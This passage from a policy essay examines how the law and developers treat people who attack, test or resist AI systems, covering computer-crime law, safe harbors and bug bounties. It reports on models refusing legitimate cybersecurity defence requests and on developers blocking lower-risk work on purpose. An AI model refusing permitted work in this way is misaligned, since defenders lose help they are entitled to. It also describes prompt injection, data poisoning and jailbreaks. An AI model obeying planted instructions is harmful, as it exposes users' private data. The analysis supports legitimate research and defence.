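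The 2020 paper reached the opposite conclusion about altered inputs. A fooled system gives a wrong answer, but nobody has corrupted, deleted or blocked anything in it. The paper considered queries to an online service, but its reasoning seems right for road signs too, because the car's software is the same before and after it passes the sign. If a sticker counted as "code", so would the patterned eyeglasses a peaceful marcher wears as a disguise, and prosecutors could treat wearing them as a federal computer crime.

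Other laws still protect passengers under the narrower reading. Prosecutors can charge a person who alters a stop sign with tampering and with causing any injuries that follow. The man who fools a bank with a check or a disguise commits fraud, and Siva Kumar and colleagues expected wire fraud charges in the check case. Laws against fraud and injury distinguish the bank robber from the protester much better than a computer law can, because they depend on deceit and harm.

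The law is less clear about who compensates a victim if nobody catches the attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues imagine a drone that crashes and injures someone because an adversarial example has fooled its camera. Courts had generally not held software companies liable for attacks by others, and they had no accepted standard of care for resisting adversarial examples by which to judge the manufacturer. The drone might also combine a university's model, free software and a commercial cloud service, so it could be hard to show which of them failed.

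### A poisoned web page

Data poisoning fits the damage rule better than the other attacks because it changes the model. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought prosecutors could treat the false records in the dosage experiment as code that damaged the system. They were less sure about a chatbot like Tay, which learned from its users, because it is hard to say when ordinary remarks become malicious or when the chatbot counts as damaged.

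Web pages raise another difficulty because their owners send nothing to AI companies, whose crawlers copy the pages. A prosecutor would have to show that an owner nevertheless caused the transmission and intended the damage. Albert and colleagues found some support in a case about cookies, small files that a website places on a visitor's computer. The court accepted that the company behind the website had knowingly caused a transmission. But Albert and colleagues call it a novel theory that a poisoner gains access to a model through someone else's training run, and they doubt that a court would necessarily accept it.

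Intent might matter most in practice. Poison Fountain's organizers say on their website that they want to damage AI systems, which would help a prosecutor prove intent. The prosecutor would still have to show that the campaign damaged a model, and nobody has shown that yet. An artist who uses Glaze can say that she only wanted to stop models from copying her style. An artist who uses Nightshade has a weaker answer, since she chose a program that teaches models false associations. Her main moral argument is that the company took her pictures without asking, but the damage rule makes no exception for that.

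The CFAA's damage rule protects computers from corruption, but it doesn't protect readers from false information. The hoax about President Trump's death changed the answers from DuckDuckGo's search feature without changing the underlying model, so it probably caused no damage in the legal sense. A page with false opening hours for a polling station might escape the CFAA for the same reason, though election law could apply.

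### Hidden instructions

The CFAA and ordinary morality differ most on prompt injection by a third party. Suppose a man plants a command on his website, and a visitor's AI assistant obeys it and sends him her private email. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, observes that the man never passed through an access gate. The assistant had permission to read both the page and the email, and the visitor didn't intend to send him anything. He clearly wronged her, but under a strict reading of *Van Buren*, it may be that nobody exceeded their access. Albert and colleagues also found that liability is harder to establish because the victim unwittingly acts as the messenger.

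Khanna proposes that Congress extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone makes an AI system act outside its user's aims. Companies that deploy agents would also owe their users reasonable protection. The first change would close the gap, but it could also cover conference organizers who hide phrases in papers to identify reviewers who use chatbots. Requiring real harm to the user would help keep such traps legal.

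Bush and Gray report that in May 2026 a Brazilian labor court fined two lawyers 84,000 reais (about $16,500) and referred them to the bar association. They had put white text in a petition to tell an AI system to contest it only superficially. The court's own AI tool detected and blocked the text. The judge didn't need a computer-crime law to punish the lawyers, holding that they had broken their duty of good faith by inserting the command, whether or not it worked. ICML took a similar approach to authors who hid requests for praise. This rule is easy to apply to lawyers and authors because, unlike a stranger with a website, they have accepted a duty of honesty.

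### Whom federal prosecutors will leave alone

The Justice Department has narrowed the CFAA in practice without changing its text. In May 2022, its *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Researchers must act solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds flaws to extort a product's owners does not qualify, even if they call it research.

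The policy also rules out federal charges based only on breaking a website's terms, which should reassure both the novelist and the researcher.

These conditions resemble the moral tests of aim and proportion, but the policy protects only people who look for security flaws. HackerOne, which benefits when more people test AI systems, has urged the department to cover other AI research. HackerOne (2025) warned that the policy still did not explicitly protect people who test AI for other harms. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women may therefore have less protection than one who looks for a way to steal its data. The policy does not protect artists or protesters unless they are also doing security research.

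Even a security researcher can't rely completely on the department's policy. Albert and colleagues point out that the department could change it at any time. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and California, for example, has a law much like the CFAA. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing, so some researchers want companies to promise not to. The safest course is to test a copy of a model on one's own computer. According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, research that accesses only the researcher's own devices doesn't violate the CFAA.

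### The copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Software is also under copyright, so the ban can affect a researcher who doesn't want to copy anything. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security research already has an exemption.

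In the last review, researchers asked for another exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, which includes bias and harmful outputs. The Copyright Office denied the request on October 25, 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. The Justice Department and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the government on communications policy, had both supported legal protection for such research.

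According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the exemption was denied mainly because the Register, Shira Perlmutter, found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the Office saw too little evidence that the section was deterring researchers. The first reason is fair, because an exemption from copyright law wouldn't restore a banned researcher's account.

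The refusal came with a useful clarification. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office said that three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201:

- using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how fast a user may send requests

The center's account is sympathetic to the clarification, describing it as a success for an advocacy group that had asked for it. It also warns that the clarification is not an exemption and doesn't cover the CFAA. That limit matters most when a banned researcher opens a new account under another name, because a company could argue that the ban ended the researcher's authorization.

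Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security. A researcher may therefore be allowed to unlock a program to test whether criminals can break into it, but not to test whether it discriminates. Both projects could protect third parties, and the moral tests don't justify treating them so differently.

The next review is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller hearing, so the security research exemption should continue. The Office has grouped the medical device proposal and the others into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027, with replies from supporters due by March 22. Renewed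 exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030. Researchers who study bias can't count on an exemption before October 2027, and they would first have to show that section 1201 itself hinders their work, which they failed to do in 2024.

### Ten state bills and no safe harbor

US states have begun to regulate the most advanced AI models. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills from seven states in August 2026. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They mostly require large developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. Like the export controls on Fable 5, they apply to the developer, not to people who get around its safeguards. None creates a new offense for researchers or contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced AI model.

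Disclose.io is concerned for researchers who use AI to test other systems, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from a tester with written permission. The wording of some bills makes this worse. Michigan's bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not distinguish between a criminal and a hired tester. California's law covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, which excludes a tester who directs the model but perhaps not one who lets an agent work alone.

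Connecticut's law has the best definition of a cyberattack: an act counts only if the person had no authorization or exceeded it. This makes authorization, the first moral test, part of the law. But the law doesn't stop a developer from refusing to authorize an honest tester.

The danger is easy to overstate, because the bills concern disasters. Their thresholds include more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and ordinary tests cause nothing close to that much harm. Disclose.io calls the effect on researchers an inference and acknowledges that AI companies refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Nobody has measured how many more requests the companies refuse because of the bills.

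### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, policing and border control, to protect them against attack. Under Article 15, the protections must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. This duty was due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

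Article 15 requires the maker of a police camera's software to protect it against a woman who disguises herself with patterned eyeglasses, just as it requires the maker of a hiring filter to protect it against fraud. It does not address people who have good reason to resist a system, and it neither makes wearing the glasses an offense nor gives her a right to wear them. Other parts of the act do protect her, by restricting live face recognition by police in public places and banning the building of face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. A European who cloaks her photographs against such scraping has a stronger moral case because the law already forbids what she is resisting.

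The attackers themselves fall under other laws. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally get into a computer system by breaching a security measure, except in minor cases. It also covers serious interference with systems and data. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's filter is a security measure, which is much the same question as whether the filter is a gate.

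Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 forbids unauthorized access to programs or data. It also forbids acts that a person knows are unauthorized, if the person intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing one. In 2006 the High Court considered the case of a teenager who had sent about five million emails to a former employer, and held that people who accept email don't consent to messages sent to disrupt their systems. A prosecutor could make the same argument about data poisoning, since a company that collects web pages hasn't agreed to receive pages designed to corrupt its model. The comparison is imperfect because the teenager sent the emails to his former employer, while an AI company's own crawler fetches the poisoned pages. The act as originally passed had no defense for good-faith research.

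China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to warn, restrict or cut off customers who use their services for illegal purposes, and to keep records and report those customers to the authorities. Separate 2021 rules on flaws in software and network products generally forbid anyone who finds a flaw from publishing it before the maker has a remedy, or from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the maker. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw. If it does, the rules would work reasonably well for a jailbreak that a filter can block, but they could stop a researcher from warning the public about a weakness that nobody can repair.

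## What do AI developers owe to those who test or resist their systems?

A developer can usually foresee how people will attack its system, such as by jailbreaking a chatbot or planting prompt injections in web pages that an agent reads. The developer chose to release the system and is in the best position to strengthen it, so it owes reasonable protection to anyone a successful attack would hurt. It should test against known attacks before release, watch for new ones, and fix the serious ones promptly. It doesn't have to stop every jailbreak, because no developer can.

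If an attack harms the user who carried it out, the developer can fairly reply that the user broke the rules. A man who jailbreaks a chatbot to get medical advice it had refused to give has little to complain about if the advice makes him ill. But a woman whose colleague uses a jailbreak to make sexual pictures of her never agreed to any rules, and the written ban didn't protect her. The victim of a prompt injection is often a customer who followed every rule. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that Anthropic's terms disclaim all warranties, including on security. Bystanders, unlike customers who sign up, have not accepted that disclaimer.

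The excuse is also weaker if the developer was warned. A landlord who leaves a lock broken after two burglaries shares the blame for the third, even though the burglar deserves more of it. For AI developers, these warnings often come from outside testers. A developer that ignores those testers, or scares them away, can't fairly use ignorance as an excuse.

### What seven developers promised in 2024

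*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None of the seven fully protected outside researchers against both lawsuits and account bans. Their safe harbors mostly covered ordinary security flaws, such as ways to break into someone's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the final decision about who was acting in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they enforced their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process.

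Most of these companies' terms banned jailbreaking, whatever the purpose. The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, but withheld most details to protect people's anonymity. In the case they described, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced other people's work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

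The risk of a ban can change what people study. Some researchers preferred models they could download, such as Llama 2, because nobody could close their accounts. Others tested milder attacks than they thought important, or told only close contacts about their findings. This evidence comes from informal conversations among Longpre's group and their colleagues, who wanted the policies changed. It also leaves out anyone too worried to start, so we can't tell from it how much research the bans prevented.

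In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, an idea that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports. Eleven months after the letter, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

### Promises on both sides

Longpre and colleagues drafted two promises for developers to make. In the legal one, a company agrees not to sue good-faith researchers. It treats their work as authorized under the CFAA, makes no claim against them under the DMCA, and waives any of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sues them, the company agrees to say publicly that they acted in good faith.

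The second promise, which they call a technical safe harbor, covers researchers' accounts, because a company that never sues anyone can still end a research project by closing an account. The company makes every reasonable effort not to penalize researchers' accounts, reviews suspensions through an open appeals process, and restores accounts it closed by mistake. It also agrees not to limit research merely because the results might hurt its business.

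In return, researchers follow the ordinary rules of ethical hacking and keep the details of a flaw private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The main novelty is that the protection would cover any unwanted model behavior, including bias and hate speech.

A company's promise to protect testers can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and in some places generating certain images is a crime even as a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to protect testers too, since US law protects them only in part. Companies can act sooner, as OpenAI did when it extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal.

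### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer now

OpenAI and Anthropic now pay outsiders to attack their models under narrow conditions. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as prompt injections that hijack a customer's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI handles jailbreaks through private campaigns, such as the one described in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). Anthropic runs an ongoing program for universal jailbreaks. The figure for the top reward in the first row of the table comes from SecurityWeek.

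| Program | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other abuse risks, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 bio bounty | One jailbreak that gets answers to all ten questions about biological and chemical risks | $25,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | A universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement |

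The three programs reward work on some of the most dangerous jailbreaks, and Anthropic gives its participants free access to a version of its latest model for authorized attacks. But a researcher who finds that a chatbot gives worse advice to women would earn nothing from any of them unless OpenAI made an exception.

Anthropic's nondisclosure agreement is hard to defend in full. Participants may not reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a method that no longer works on Claude may still work on a competitor's model. But an agreement with no end date lets the company hide an embarrassing result. In its bug bounty for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It could do the same for jailbreaks, but with a longer delay and without releasing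 the exact wording.

People outside these programs are less clearly protected. Anthropic accepts reports of universal jailbreaks through a public form, and in July 2026 it announced a HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. But its disclosure policy and main bug bounty both exclude jailbreaks, and the safe harbor in each covers only research that Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", has followed the policy. So someone who finds a jailbreak while using her own account and reports it has no clear promise that Anthropic won't close the account.

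OpenAI also has a network of outside testers. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects them, commissions their work and decides who tests what, and some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers are authorized, but those who depend on the company for their next assignment aren't independent of it.

Researchers can also take jailbreaks to 0DIN, a separate bug bounty for generative AI. 0DIN announced in June that it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when the US government's order took the model offline, though it has a commercial reason to advertise that number. 0DIN can't stop a developer from banning a researcher it pays.

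### HackerOne's safe harbor

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company using its platform can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they get around technical protections. It also exempts their research from terms of service that would get in the way, and speaks up for them if someone else takes legal action. Good faith covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", as long as researchers try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. Researchers who withhold findings until they get paid, or copy a model to build a competing product, may lose the protection.

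This safe harbor statement is broader than the Justice Department's policy, which protects only security research, and would also cover a test for bias. But it contains no appeals process and no promise to restore a suspended account. It binds only the company that adopts it, and only for systems that company owns or controls. A researcher who tests a shop's chatbot under the shop's safe harbor could still lose her account with the developer of the chatbot's underlying model.

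Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, while its older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default for every new program. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which systems a company lets people test.

HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bug bounty on the platform doesn't show that the company had adopted the AI safe harbor. Anthropic's policy also conflicts with HackerOne's advice that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and shouldn't withdraw protection afterward. If the company and the researcher disagree, HackerOne says they should look to the profession's best practices. That is better than "sole determination", but HackerOne doesn't say who would settle the disagreement.

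### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for a smaller group. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to such a model after its release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing the evaluators. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing the model or publishing their findings. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. A company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days.

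This comes close to combining the legal and technical promises that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and a 30-day limit is far better for the public than a permanent nondisclosure agreement. But the developer still chooses the evaluators and can argue about what number is adequate. It can also skip this step if it can show that a model is about as safe as one already assessed. The promise doesn't clearly cover a student who finds a jailbreak at home, because she isn't one of the chosen evaluators.

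### Criminals who pose as researchers

The obvious objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would claim to be researchers. How much such a claim should count depends on who makes it:

odds that a user is honest, after the claim = odds before × (share of honest users who make the claim ÷ share of criminals who make it)

If criminals say "I'm a security researcher" as often as researchers do, the claim doesn't help tell them apart. But if an independent body checks people's credentials, and 90% of researchers pass but only 3% of criminals do, researchers are 30 times as likely to pass. Passing would then raise the odds that someone is a researcher rather than a criminal from even to 30 to 1.

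Longpre and colleagues would base legal safe harbor on what a person did, judged afterward, so no one would have to trust that person in advance. A thief could not gain protection by claiming to be a researcher. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise rejects blanket immunity and would require people to show that they met the conditions for protection.

Judging a researcher's good faith afterward works less well for decisions about account access. If a company lets a supposed researcher extract instructions for making a virus more contagious, it can't take them back when it later discovers bad faith. For the most dangerous subjects, someone should check the researcher before the test. For bias, rudeness or copied artwork, the company can allow the test and investigate if something looks wrong.

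The second objection is that companies would be judging their own critics. Midjourney had an interest in how the artist's research turned out. Anthropic's dispute with Cathedral raised the same problem, because Anthropic both wrote the rules and decided whether the tester had broken them.

Longpre and colleagues answer both objections by proposing outside reviewers. Universities or nonprofits would approve researchers, give them access through the organization's own account, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an expert body, modeled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States, could set the standards for good-faith testing.

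Outside review also has weaknesses. A developer could choose friendly partners, and a university may have little time for a freelance illustrator with a complaint about image generators. So anyone whose account is closed should be able to appeal to someone outside the company, whether or not they belong to an institution. The company should still be able to suspend a suspicious account immediately, but it should have to give a reason and meet a deadline for the review.

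### Safeguards that shut out defenders

Developers also owe something to people who need their models to protect other systems. Safeguards on commercial models hindered the investigation into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that investigators had to submit many real attack commands, and that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Using the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, the security team finished in hours what would usually take days. Keeping the data in-house was another advantage, but a smaller company might not have had the equipment or skill to run such a model during an attack.

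In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of refusal happens. They used 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computers against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3.

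| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorization or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those words from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. Distrusting an unsupported claim would be reasonable, since a criminal can easily make one, but it means that an honest user can make a refusal more likely by explaining herself.

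The models date from 2024, so these percentages don't describe current models. The researchers also counted vague answers as refusals, and identified refusals using software that looks for typical phrases. Because every request was legitimate, the study couldn't measure how many attacks the same caution prevented.

More recent safeguards are deliberately strict. In its July 2026 guide, Anthropic says it expects Fable 5 to block activities including penetration testing and bug bounty work until the company has better ways to identify trustworthy users. It also admits blocking "a large fraction" of lower-risk requests as a safety margin. It classes incident response and malware analysis as benign, so a company in Hugging Face's position should now get help from Fable, unless the safety margin blocks its requests by mistake.

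Anthropic and OpenAI both offer looser limits to security professionals who prove their identity. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards*, a November 2026 blog post by a product engineer, describes what happened after Claude found a security flaw in the engineer's own product. The fix needed only one line, but the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption meant sending an identity document, waiting several business days and giving up special limits on how long Anthropic keeps data, with no guarantee of approval.

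Even approved users have complained. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes professionals who got a full answer one day and a refusal to the same request on another. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained that testers need help with attacks because it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Some teams have moved to models they can run themselves, partly because details of an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars and they don't want those details to leave their organization.

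techtipsy argues that criminals simply use models without safeguards, so the limits hurt only honest people. The evidence is more complicated. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the security group Cisco Talos studied logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed. The hackers mostly used closed models and got past the safeguards easily. People who leave their logs lying around may not be typical, but the finding suggests that criminals value these models and would gain something if developers dropped the safeguards altogether. It also suggests that the safeguards cost criminals little, which makes it harder to justify a high cost to defenders.

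Researchers disagree about how to draw the line better. Campbell and colleagues want models to infer a user's intent from a longer conversation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring stated intent and judging a request by weighing how much it would help an attack against how much it would help a defense and how often honest users need it. This approach is safer when users are anonymous, because anyone can invent a motive. But it can't distinguish a hired tester from a thief, which requires checking the user's identity and permission.

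A developer that blocks honest professionals owes them a verification process that works. Defenders should be able to register before an emergency, since nobody can wait several days during a break-in, and once they are approved, the system should answer them consistently. The developer should collect no more personal information than it needs and let people appeal a refusal. It should also publish how often it blocks legitimate work, because developers currently have more reason to count the attacks they stop than the repairs they prevent.

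### People who never chose to be users

Many people who resist AI systems don't want access to them. An illustrator wants a company not to use her pictures, and a rejected job applicant wants a fair decision. Neither has a contract with the developer, so the developer's terms of service can't settle what it owes them.

Developers should make opting out easy and respect the choice of anyone who does. Clearview AI failed this standard by demanding a government ID, which made people give more data to a company that already had too much. Requiring a separate form for every company also fails it. A notice in robots.txt is easy to post, and signatories of the EU code agree to obey it. But an artist's notice doesn't cover copies of her pictures that other people may have posted on their own sites. So a company that detects Glaze or Nightshade in a picture should treat it as an opt-out and exclude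 the picture from every training run.

People also need a way to dispute what a system decides about them. EU data protection law gives them a right to human review of certain fully automated decisions. The company that uses a hiring filter has to provide the reviewer, but the developer can build software that records the grounds for each rejection and lets a person overrule it. The review has to happen while the job is still open. Appeals that work also protect the developer, because applicants who can get a mistake corrected have less reason and less justification to trick the software.

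Companies shouldn't treat everyone who evades their systems as an attacker. A bank whose software can't read a customer's face may ask her to bring identification to a branch, but it shouldn't put her on a list of suspected fraudsters. A website that finds a cloaked photograph has no reason to report the person who posted it. If users of a photo site submit hundreds of altered pictures to get the right labels, this may look like an attack in the company's logs. The company can limit the requests to protect its service, but it should also find out why the labels were wrong.

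Developers may still fix flaws that make their software easy to fool. But if the maker of a face recognition system repairs the flaw that patterned glasses exploit, it should then screen its customers, as Albert and colleagues urged. It could also require any police force that buys the improved version to delete every face that doesn't match a named suspect.
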